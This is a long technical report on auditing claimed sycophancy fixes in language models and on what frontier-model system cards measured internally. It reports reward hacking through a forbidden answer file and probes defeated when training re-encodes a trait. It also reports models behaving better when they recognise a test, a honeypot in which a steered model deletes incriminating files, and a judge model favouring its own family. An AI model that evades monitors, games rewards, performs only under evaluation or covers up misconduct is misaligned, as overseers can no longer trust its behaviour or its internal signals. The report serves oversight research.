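$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes what the model writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes how it encodes a given reply}}$$

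If a developer uses the probe's score as a plain number in the reward, training pushes the model only to change what it writes. Passing gradients through the probe also directly pushes the model to encode the same reply differently, which can lower the score without improving the reply.

Fel and colleagues compared these methods on reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle whose answer was in a forbidden file. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalizing a probe score suppressed this behavior regardless of how the gradients were routed, and the model learned to solve the puzzles without the file.

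They repeated the comparison for harmful replies, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. The table shows how well the probes worked after training. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two groups, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Task and measure | Old probe before training | Old probe, gradients through the probe | Refitted linear probe, gradients through the probe | Old probe, score used only as a reward |
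|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmfulness, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Every checkpoint processed the same held-out texts, so changes in the model's writing can't explain the drops. In both tasks, refitting the linear probe recovered nearly all of the lost signal, which suggests the information was re-encoded rather than removed. In the harmfulness task, a nonlinear probe improved on the refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gain was about the same in models trained without a harm penalty.

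Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so part of the fall in the reward-hacking figures from 0.98 to 0.57 could come from both groups' scores moving to the same side of the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown whether the probe still ranked one group above the other. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one training run per setting, whereas the reward-hacking figures average three.

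Another test strengthens the gradient explanation. The team started with a harm penalty computed on a frozen copy of the model, then added a penalty whose gradients passed through the old probe. The second penalty lowered the old probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

After longer training, with 400 updates using gradients through the probe, the old probe's AUROC in Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones. Reversing the ranking gives 0.70, which means the score still carries information. A score that far below 0.5 therefore suggests that training changed how the model encodes the trait rather than erasing it.

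Moving the old monitor to another layer didn't solve the problem. The penalty acted at layer 19, but old probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. Refitted linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, so at L4 the evaluator should fit a new probe at each layer.

A probe can still work after a large change in direction. Training Mistral with the frozen model's score as a reward turned the difference of means for harmfulness by about 50°, but the old probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A low cosine similarity is therefore a reason to test the probe again, and its accuracy on held-out texts should decide whether it has failed.

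An evaluator auditing a claimed sycophancy fix should ask the developer which probes were used in training and whether gradients passed through them. A probe the developer never used is a better choice for the audit than any of these, which are poor choices, though it can also fail if its direction is nearly the same as theirs.

### Readable information and used information

Refitting can produce the opposite error, in which a probe finds a concept that no longer affects the model's answers. Libon and colleagues found that a refitted probe could detect harmfulness whether or not training had reduced harmful compliance. When they kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, but a linear probe fitted from scratch afterward had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as in the original models. Harmfulness was also still readable in the models trained against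 a fixed probe, which kept complying with harmful requests.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between a probe and the model it examines as a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that how well a probe could read a property in the language model BERT was not correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

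Nonlinear probes are especially prone to this error. When Goodfire's team erased the unwanted input's linear direction in a small network before any training, a nonlinear probe could still explain about 94% of the input's variation. A layer of random neurons mixes its inputs in so many ways that a strong probe can usually recover them. The untrained network can't have learned to use the input, so a probe's success at L3 is weak evidence of masking unless other evidence shows that the model uses the concept.

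Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed, removes the target information and measures how the model's behavior changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test. Researchers check that the model contains the information, remove it, and compare the effect with that of removing an equal amount of random information. They then restore the information to see whether performance returns. The paper argues for using LEACE or mean projection to remove the information, since both should be more precise than the original method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it finds.

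If erasing a refitted sycophancy direction reduces sycophancy much more than erasing a random direction does, the model was using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the concept, or it may be using a nonlinear copy that the linear eraser left behind. Goodfire's repeatedly erased network would have appeared not to use the unwanted input, because erasing its linear direction barely reduced its accuracy. A null result is more convincing when a nonlinear probe also fails to detect the concept.

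If a fix stops the model from ever giving in on the test questions, removal can't make it give in less. Evaluators can instead measure the probability of the user's wrong answer, which may still rise with pressure while the model's final choice stays right. They can also use prompts outside the developer's tests on which some sycophancy remains.

Activation patching doesn't require the evaluator to know how the model encodes the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes removal, which tests whether the model's behavior depends on the information, from patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior. An evaluator could patch the whole activation between runs with and without the user's opinion, as Wang and colleagues did. If this changes the answer much more than copying only the projection on the refitted direction, the direction misses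 much of the opinion's influence. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found such a gap with their swap test in a model that had no sycophancy fix, so the evaluator also needs to measure the gap in the original model for comparison.

Retraining gives another kind of evidence. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret, although a probe still detected the secret perfectly. One step of training on the secret brought it back, while fifty steps of other training did not. Suppressed sycophancy could behave the same way, but its fast return would be weaker evidence that the trait had remained. A model can't guess a secret, whereas almost any chat model can probably learn to flatter from a few examples. A retraining test for sycophancy therefore needs a comparison with a similar model that was never very sycophantic.

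### The order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, and some results make later ones unnecessary. For a claimed sycophancy fix, a sensible order is:

1. Test behavior on prompts the developer didn't use, with separate scores for false claims, opinions and praise. Include users who are right. If the model is still sycophantic in ordinary conversations, the claim is already too broad, and the internal checks can only help explain why.

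2. Give the original and fixed models the same texts, written without any instruction to flatter. Run the old probe on both, and report its AUROC, the average score of each group and the share of texts above the old threshold.

3. Fit a new linear probe to each model with the same recipe, and test it on new questions and new wording. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the words, and avoid scripted replies like those in Goodfire's sycophancy test.

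4. If the new linear probe fails, or if the fix involved erasing a direction, fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer and new linear probes at later ones. Fit them to the original model as well. If they work there and all fail on the fixed model, erasure is the best explanation, although a more complex encoding remains possible.

5. If any new probe works, test whether the model uses what it found. Steer the fixed model along the refitted direction, remove that direction, and patch whole activations between matched prompts. Compare each effect with a random direction or an unrelated patch, and with the same intervention in the original model. Score agreement with true claims too. Masking becomes the better explanation if these interventions still change how far the model defers to users, especially on prompts outside the developer's tests.

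6. Repeat the behavioral tests and the refitted probes on the checkpoint that the developer will release. Later stages of training can undo a fix, as continued training did in Goodfire's linear model.

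## What release audits have measured inside frontier models

Anyone who can use a chatbot can run the first of these checks. The others require the model's activations, which only the developer has for commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Evidence about what happens inside these models therefore comes mostly from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. A few cards include a white-box audit, a pre-release examination that uses the model's activations or weights as well as its outputs.

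Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the first such audit of a frontier model, to the company's knowledge. Part of the audit used prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, but Anthropic tracked no direction or feature for sycophancy itself and reported no experiment on whether the model's answers still depend on what the user wants to hear. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 is less sycophantic therefore rests on its behavior, since the internal measurements are consistent with that claim but don't test it.

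### The behavioral evidence for Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic measured sycophancy with five sets of single-turn prompts. Four sets were synthetic, and the fifth was a smaller hand-written set about users with severe mental illness or delusional thinking. The prompts targeted failures such as praising a terrible business idea or inventing errors in correct code because the user asked for debugging. Sonnet 4.5 had significantly lower rates of sycophancy on both types of prompt.

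Anthropic also had another model hold longer simulated conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and score them. Sonnet 4.5 scored as much less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and much less prone to encouraging delusions. The company expected it to be much more direct, on average, than any other recent popular model.

Another result in the same card complicates this. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, the model put the figure at 25% to 40%. When the user claimed 70%, the model put it at 5% to 25%. A bare claim from a user is weak evidence, so the two answers should have been about the same, or perhaps leaned slightly toward each claim, but the model gave the lower answer to the higher claim.

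Anthropic notes that this contrarianism is consistent with the drop in sycophancy but seems to go too far in at least some cases. In this example, the answer still depended heavily on the user's claim but went against it, which most sycophancy tests would count as an improvement. One pair of conversations isn't enough to establish how common the pattern is, but it is a reason for tests to vary the user's claim in both directions.

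### Comparing features between checkpoints

In the first internal method, Anthropic looked for features whose activity changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint from this stage. It confirmed that the dictionary of features still worked on other checkpoints because the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable. It then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the finished model on several datasets.

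For a feature $j$, the change is the difference between two averages over tokens:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{t=1}^{N_1} a_j^{\text{final}}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{t=1}^{N_0} a_j^{\text{early}}(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the feature's activity at token $t$, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of tokens processed by the early and final checkpoints. Researchers can use this method without a hypothesis about what changed. It ranks the features for each dataset, and researchers then have to interpret them.

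The audit used eight datasets. Four contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, including blackmail and research sabotage. One contained questions about the model's opinions of itself, humans and society, and another was the hand-written sycophancy set. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mostly as controls. The audit left out the four synthetic sycophancy sets, so the internal comparison did not cover the prompts about bad business plans or correct code.

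Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content became more active over training on the misconduct scenarios. Because of this finding, the auditors turned to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Feature activity changed very little on pretraining documents but a lot on generic chat questions, mostly in features that track conversation formatting.

The table below lists the ten features that grew most on the sycophancy prompts, with slightly reworded labels. If a feature with the same label was also in the top ten on the generic chat questions, the last column gives its rank there.

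| Rank | Label | Rank on generic chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanatory and descriptive technical language | – |
| 2 | Helpful, accommodating assistant replies | – |
| 3 | Beginning of a user's prompt or question | 1 |
| 4 | Encyclopedic and factual content | – |
| 5 | Colon in the label that opens a user's first turn | 2 |
| 6 | Formal instructions and procedures | – |
| 7 | Words that structure discourse and reasoning | – |
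| 8 | Word fragments and formatting boundaries | – |
| 9 | Colon in the label that opens Claude's turn | 7 (similar label) |
| 10 | Balanced discussion that acknowledges complexity | – |

Anthropic focuses on the features for factual explanation and suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts where it used to agree with users, which would match the behavioral results. That is a reasonable interpretation of the features ranked first and fourth. But the second-ranked feature, for accommodating replies, sounds closer to sycophancy than to its absence, and at least two of the others grew just as prominently in ordinary chat. None of the ten labels is about agreement, praise or deference.

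A fall in a feature for flattery would have been more direct evidence. Anthropic also computed which features shrank most on each dataset, but the notable examples it describes come from other prompts. On the misconduct scenarios, the features that shrank included one for "mystical", often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. On the opinion questions, the feature that shrank most represented an AI reflecting on itself.

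### Why the feature list can't settle the question

The averages may mostly reflect what each checkpoint wrote. Anthropic measured feature activity on the prompts alone for the synthetic misconduct scenarios, but included the model's replies for the other misconduct evaluations. It warns that feature activity in those other evaluations could simply reflect what the model had already written. A feature for assistant replies ranks high in the sycophancy results, which suggests that those figures included replies too.

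If each checkpoint was measured on its own replies, a feature's average activity could change even if both checkpoints respond identically to any given sentence. Suppose a feature has activity 10 on every token of factual explanation and 0 everywhere else. If explanation makes up 30% of the early checkpoint's text and 60% of the final model's, the feature's average rises from 3 to 6. This rise comes entirely from the text effect described earlier, which Anthropic could have isolated by having both checkpoints read the same replies.

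The comparison also uses one dictionary for every checkpoint, much as an audit might reuse an old probe. Stable reconstruction error shows that the dictionary still describes most of the activation, but sycophancy accounts for only a small part of it and could move to a new direction without raising the error much. A flattery feature could then shrink because the model had re-encoded the concept, even if the model had not become less sycophantic.

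Comparing an early checkpoint with the finished model captures everything that post-training changed, including the basics of holding a conversation. The studies of open models found that one training stage can raise sycophancy while another lowers it, and this comparison would hide those separate effects. To examine a particular fix, Anthropic would have to compare the checkpoints just before and just after it.

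The list is therefore compatible with all four results of a fix. Even a model that remained sycophantic about business plans could produce the same list by explaining more facts to users with delusions. Distinguishing the four results requires an intervention. The audit included one for evaluation awareness, in which Anthropic suppressed selected directions and compared the effects with those for random features. Anthropic reported no such experiment on directions for praise or agreement.

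### Amplifying the difference in output probabilities

Anthropic's second method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates whatever distinguishes two models. Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each step, the method combines the scores $\ell$ of the model under study with those of an earlier one:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{previous}})$$

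With $\alpha = 0$, the text comes from the target model, and with $\alpha = -1$ it comes from the previous one. Positive values go past the target in the same direction. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the formula is equivalent to

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{target}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{previous}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so a token gains probability to the extent that the target already favors it more than the previous model did.

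The invented figures below treat three ways of opening a reply as single tokens, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Opening | Previous model | Target model | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's idea | 80% | 60% | 35.4% |
| A neutral start | 18% | 34% | 50.5% |
| A blunt objection | 2% | 6% | 14.1% |

An auditor reading 20 replies from the target model would expect to see about one blunt objection and could easily dismiss it, whereas 20 amplified replies would contain about three. The method is therefore useful for finding behaviors that training has made more likely but that are still rare.

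There is a connection to the formula for ideal preference training given at the start. If training with reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$ turned the previous model $\pi_0$ into the target, then the amplified model is

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1+\alpha}{\beta}\, r\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. This equivalence is exact only for the probabilities of whole replies under ideal training. The method works one token at a time, and real training is never ideal. Still, the equivalence explains why amplified text can serve as a rough preview of the same training taken further.

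Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier checkpoint and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. On the misconduct scenarios, amplification made the model mention more often that it was being tested. On the other datasets, the most notable change was that the model became blunter. When a user got facts wrong, the amplified model sometimes began its reply with a "reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to the reduction in sycophancy and warns that pushing such fixes too far could make a model rude.

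This is the audit's best evidence that training moved Sonnet 4.5 away from flattery, since the effect appeared against both comparison models. But Anthropic plotted the rate of test recognition against $\alpha$ and gave no rate for the blunt replies. The method also uses only the model's outputs, though in finer detail than ordinary sampling does. The same amplified text could come from a model that had stopped relying on the user's opinion or from one that had only learned a blunter manner.

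A reply can be both blunt and sycophantic. A model might tell a user who complains about a quarrel with their brother, "Your brother is an idiot and you did nothing wrong."

### What the Opus 4.5 audit added

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to measuring sycophancy internally. The company again compared an early post-training checkpoint with the finished model, using a dictionary of about 3 million features from the middle layer. On a set of simulated sycophancy prompts, the features that grew most included one for hedged replies (rank 2) and one for scientific explanations of supernatural phenomena (rank 10). A feature for an AI expressing appreciation and empathy to users ranked 8th among those that shrank most.

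Anthropic takes these changes as signs that sycophantic replies decreased. The fall in expressed appreciation is more relevant to sycophancy than anything in the Sonnet 4.5 list, because models flatter users partly by thanking and validating them. But empathy can also be warranted, and the label doesn't separate warranted empathy from flattery. Hedging is ambiguous too, since a vague answer is one way to avoid telling users they are wrong. If these averages included the model's replies, they too may reflect only a change in the text.

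Anthropic inspected the top ten features that grew and the top ten that shrank, but published only those it considered notable and interpretable. For the sycophancy prompts, these were two that grew and one that shrank. The unpublished features could strengthen or weaken Anthropic's interpretation. The card also gives only ranks, not the size of each change, so the rank-8 feature might have fallen by half or hardly at all.

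Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features on transcripts from reinforcement learning. A feature labeled "blunt speech" became substantially more active over training, which the company thought might be a by-product of training against excessive sycophancy. This is consistent with the amplification results in Sonnet 4.5. But the transcripts change as the model learns, so the increase may again reflect a change in the text.

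Another experiment suggests that the finished model still represents sycophancy well. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 transcripts of conversations, presented as documents to analyze, and let it write the analysis. When the conversations were personal and sensitive, it frequently assessed whether the assistant had been sycophantic. Training therefore probably did not erase the concept, but this is not evidence that it masked the trait.

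Anthropic scored only one of the card's interventions for sycophancy, and it suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. That experiment can show whether recognizing a test affects sycophancy, but not how the model represents sycophancy or uses that representation.

The behavioral evidence was broader than for Sonnet 4.5. In about 1,800 simulated investigations per model, sycophancy was lower than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic also tested the models on real conversations, submitted by users as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had validated beliefs that appeared disconnected from reality. It removed the system prompt and had each model write new replies at 260 points in these conversations. Some prompts already contained replies that encouraged the user, so the model had to change course mid-conversation.

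Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose training had put more weight on pushback. Haiku could come across as harsh, and Anthropic suggests that its efforts to make Opus gentler may explain the gap. The test favors newer models because Anthropic chose conversations in which older ones had failed. A new model that was just as sycophantic overall but had different weak points would score better. Anthropic acknowledges that gains might be specific to these contexts.

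### Later releases

Internal testing did not expand with every later release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, reports a new best result on behavioral tests of sycophancy. The company left out interpretability investigations because it expected the model to behave much like the more capable Opus 4.6, which it had examined in greater depth. That may be a sensible use of researchers' time, but it means the sycophancy result was not checked against the model's internals.

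For Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, Anthropic returned to internal methods. The table of contents of its system card lists a section on white-box analyses, including parts on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and on overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that section, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, emotion vectors, and a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, though these descriptions can include made-up details.

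The summary lists applications to rule-breaking during training, destructive actions, cover-ups and evaluation awareness, but not sycophancy. A companion page, *Section 4b*, gives reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress as examples of the concepts monitored during training. In its later card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again applied interpretability to misconduct and concluded that the model recognizes some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

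Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that sycophancy has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone have become slightly more common. The card's summary mentions internal representations only in connection with evaluation awareness.

Sonnet 5 also shows how much measured sycophancy depends on the definition. The Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 audits defined it as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. Shapira and colleagues instead tested whether models adopt a user's suggested answer, and Sonnet 5 usually did, though some suggestions were correct. A model can improve a great deal on praise and validation and still readily defer to users on facts.

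The table summarizes the audits by release. "Not examined" leaves open whether the developer made such a measurement.

| Release | Sycophancy in behavioral tests | Internal method | Applied to sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Significantly lower on dedicated prompts; large improvement in simulated conversations | Feature comparison, output amplification, steering | Partly: features compared on one set of sycophancy prompts; amplified replies became blunter |
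| Claude Opus 4.5 | New low in simulated conversations; worse than Haiku 4.5 on 260 real turns | Feature comparison, feature monitoring, steering | Partly: features compared on sycophancy prompts; a bluntness feature monitored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | New best | None | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not examined | Features, emotion vectors, descriptions of activations | Not among the applications in the third-party summary |
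| Claude Sonnet 5 | Markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 | Reading of internal test recognition | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| OpenAI models, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Google models | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

### Labels, judges and access

Every conclusion from a feature list depends on the features' labels. Anthropic interprets a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. A language model writes the labels for most features, and people rewrite the labels for a few of the important ones. No one had rewritten any of the ten labels on Sonnet 4.5's sycophancy list.

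Human-written labels can be puzzling too. The feature that grew most on the financial-crime scenarios is labeled as sexual roleplay. In Opus 4.5, a feature for fraud and deception was active when a prompt asked the model to play a human character for a harmless purpose. Anthropic could not determine whether the model was classifying the roleplay as deceptive or checking that it wasn't.

The same uncertainty would apply to a feature for flattery, which might be active because the model is about to flatter or because it has recognized flattery as an option and will avoid it. The Mythos Preview audit found something similar with features for transgressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering them at moderate strength promoted the action, while steering them more strongly led the model to refuse. A feature's effects can also change during post-training, so the same label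 may mean different things at the two checkpoints. A rise or fall in a feature is therefore weak evidence about behavior unless the feature has also been steered at several strengths.

The behavioral scores need outside checks as well, because Anthropic often uses Claude models as judges. Sonnet 4.5 scored the main audit of Opus 4.5. In a later test, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 gave more lenient safety scores to transcripts that appeared to come from Claude. This matters less when a comparison includes only Claude models, since all of them would benefit. For comparisons with other developers' models, Anthropic averaged the scores of three judges from different companies.

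Outside testing has covered risks other than sycophancy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent eight days testing an early version of Opus 4.5, focusing on whether the model would sabotage safety research. Its published conclusions are about behavior and include no measurements of activations. They neither support nor contradict the sycophancy results.

Anthropic chose the prompts, trained the dictionary, interpreted the features and decided which to publish. There is no sign that it made these choices to flatter its models, and the cards include unwelcome findings such as the contrarian answers on vitamin D. But outsiders can't rerun the comparison on different prompts or look at the features Anthropic left out, because they would need the weights of both checkpoints or a record of their activations.

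Developers could more easily give outside evaluators access to amplification. It needs only the two models' scores for each possible next token, so evaluators could run it on their own sycophancy prompts without the developer sharing any weights.

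## Whether good behavior depends on recognizing a test

In one test of political sycophancy, Anthropic had another Claude model play a user talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three times the user stated a strong opinion, received a nuanced answer and immediately switched to the opposite opinion. Sonnet 4.5 refused to flatter the user, objected that people don't change their minds this way, and added, "I think you're testing me - seeing if I'll just validate whatever you say".

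The reply wasn't sycophantic, and a real user who kept reversing position like this might deserve the same frankness. But it doesn't show how the model would have replied to a more convincing user. A model that is frank only when it recognizes a test would do well in evaluations and still flatter real users.

A sycophancy probe would not reveal this. Suppose a model's tendency to agree with a user is

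$$s = e + (1-t)\,p$$

where $e$ is the evidence for the user's claim, $p$ is pressure from the user, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 with how strongly the model recognizes a test. When $t$ is 1, pressure has no effect on the answer, so steering along the pressure direction does nothing and the model seems not to rely on it. In an ordinary conversation $t$ is 0 and pressure counts in full. A probe for $p$ works equally well in both cases. In the terms used earlier, the concept is active elsewhere, but adding more test prompts may not expose it, because the model may recognize those as tests too.

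### How often the model mentioned a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the test or refused to go along with it in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's simulated audits. In the UK AI Security Institute's own scenarios, an early version made such remarks in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Yet when the institute directly asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. Anthropic thinks the ability to recognize tests was already present early in post-training, and that later training made the recognition more prominent.

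Anthropic also made its audits more realistic by having a second model reject implausible messages before Sonnet 4.5 saw them. Recognition of tests fell by about 25%, and misaligned behavior, Anthropic's catch-all for harmful or unwanted conduct, rose by about 5%. This suggests that the model's good behavior depends slightly on recognizing a test.

Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test and scoring the rest works only if the model always mentions a test when it recognizes one. To find out whether unspoken recognition also affected behavior, Anthropic had to change the model's activations.

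### The inhibition experiment

Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent the recognition of a test. Four were features that became more active over training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They were labeled fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. Six more features, including one for living in a simulation or dream, came from less systematic searches.

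The last four directions came from pairs of prompts. For one, the researchers took the activation at the end of a sentence describing the assistant as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and subtracted the activation at the end of a sentence describing it as an AI talking with a user. Another pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario."

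The researchers inhibited each direction by steering against it at every token. For the features, they set the steering strength to a fixed multiple of the residual stream's average norm at that layer. For the prompt pairs, they multiplied each raw difference by the same constant, so they steered against some directions more strongly than others. They chose the strengths by trial and error, since steering that is too weak changes nothing and steering that is too strong garbles the text, and they excluded garbled transcripts.

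As a control, the researchers inhibited ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the selected ones, to test whether any sufficiently strong intervention would make the model misbehave.

The table gives the results. Honeypots are scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has a tempting opportunity to do something wrong.

| Scenario | Unmodified model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, inhibited | Claude Sonnet 4, unmodified |
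|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Inhibiting the random features reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature was run on all 100 prompts, there were about 1,000 runs without a failure, so a rate of 8% or 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on one to a few failures in 50 runs.

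In one honeypot, the model has been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses, and it does not mention a test in the refusal that Anthropic published. When Anthropic inhibited the direction for testing versus conversation, the model deleted the files. This is one case, but it suggests that recognizing a test can influence a model's reply even when the reply doesn't mention it.

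Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer simulated audits, using 50 scenarios. Inhibiting at least two directions, the feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between fictional and real, increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and go along with leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing bad aims of its own. No inhibited version scored worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

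Anthropic describes no sycophancy results from these experiments. Its hand-written sycophancy prompts appear only in the comparison of features between checkpoints. The simulated audits normally include a sycophancy score, but for the inhibited runs Anthropic describes harmful compliance instead. Going along with a leading scenario resembles deferring to a user, which is a good reason to measure sycophancy the same way, but the harmful compliance results can't replace that measurement.

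### How much of the improvement depended on recognition

Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and Sonnet 4.5 on none. Inhibiting the most effective direction made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave on 8% or 9%, which removed roughly three-quarters or more of its improvement. Inhibiting most other directions removed less than half of the improvement, and inhibiting some removed none. On research sabotage, inhibiting any one direction removed at most about 5% to 15% of the improvement. On financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, whichever direction was inhibited.

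Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains only part of the improvement over earlier models. The numbers support this, though the margins vary widely. With that recognition inhibited, the model still did far better than Sonnet 4 on sabotage, but only barely better on the worst honeypot result.

That comparison may be unfair to Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers inhibited recognition in it but not in Sonnet 4. Anthropic expects other Claude models to depend on recognition to some degree. If so, inhibiting recognition in Sonnet 4 would raise its figure above 11% and widen the gap. Sonnet 4.5's figure of 8% or 9% is also the highest of 14 attempts, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. But inhibition may have left some recognition in place, so even the highest figure could be too low.

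The same experiment on an earlier checkpoint gives more evidence that training had improved something other than test recognition. That checkpoint occasionally misbehaved even without inhibition. Inhibiting most of the directions completely stopped it from mentioning tests, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. The finished model misbehaved less under the same inhibition, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its behavior improved in a way that doesn't depend on recognizing tests. That is plausible, but the inhibition may have been less effective on the finished model. If that model recognized tests more strongly, or in more ways, the same inhibition would have left more of that recognition intact.

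Anthropic also checked whether the directions mattered without any intervention. It took ten replies from the earlier checkpoint to each of the 100 honeypots and used the activity of its first four features to predict which replies would be misaligned. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. They were even less accurate when the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone. So differences in these features explain little of the variation in behavior across honeypots. They might explain more of the difference in behavior between honeypots and ordinary requests, but the dataset contained no ordinary requests.

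### What else inhibition may disturb

The random features show that a push of the same size is not enough to cause misbehavior, but the selected directions may affect more than the recognition of tests. For example, the feature for fake or suspicious content makes words such as "fraud" more likely. Suppressing that feature may make a model slower to notice that a request is fraudulent, and the model would then comply more often in real use as well.

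Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix test recognition with something closer to ethics, but considers this less likely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad behavior. It also notes that in the file-deletion case the model did not reason about the deletion at all, as the unmodified model usually does when it misbehaves, and that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

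Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, leave the same ambiguity. Inhibition modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than its evaluations suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the evaluations would be accurate. thezvi remarks that it should not be so difficult to find out which is right.

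thezvi also reports that the steering reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about tests without having much effect on recognition that it left unstated. A small change in behavior is then weak evidence that behavior doesn't depend on recognition, because the model may still have recognized the test.

This objection is even stronger for sycophancy. The feature for fake or suspicious content is active on false statements, so suppressing it might make the model agree that Nice is the capital of France because it no longer detects the error. The model would then agree with more false claims, and it would seem to have been honest only because it recognized the test. The direction for testing versus conversation would be a better choice, since neither of its prompts mentions truth.

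### Settings that do not look like tests

If a model behaves well when nothing suggests a test, recognizing a test can't explain that behavior. Anthropic makes this argument about Sonnet 4.5. For most of the traits Anthropic studied, the model's behavior in evaluations did not differ significantly from its behavior late in training or in pilot use inside and outside the company. In many of the less contrived scenarios, the model never mentioned a test, and the scenarios where it did would have seemed suspicious to a human reader too.

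The financial-crime scenarios fit this argument well. The model mentioned a test in only 10% of them and never misbehaved, with or without inhibition. But Anthropic gives no separate pilot result for sycophancy. The single-turn sycophancy prompts, such as a request for feedback on a terrible business idea, look much more like ordinary use than a honeypot does, so there is less reason to think the model recognized them as tests, though Anthropic does not say how often it did.

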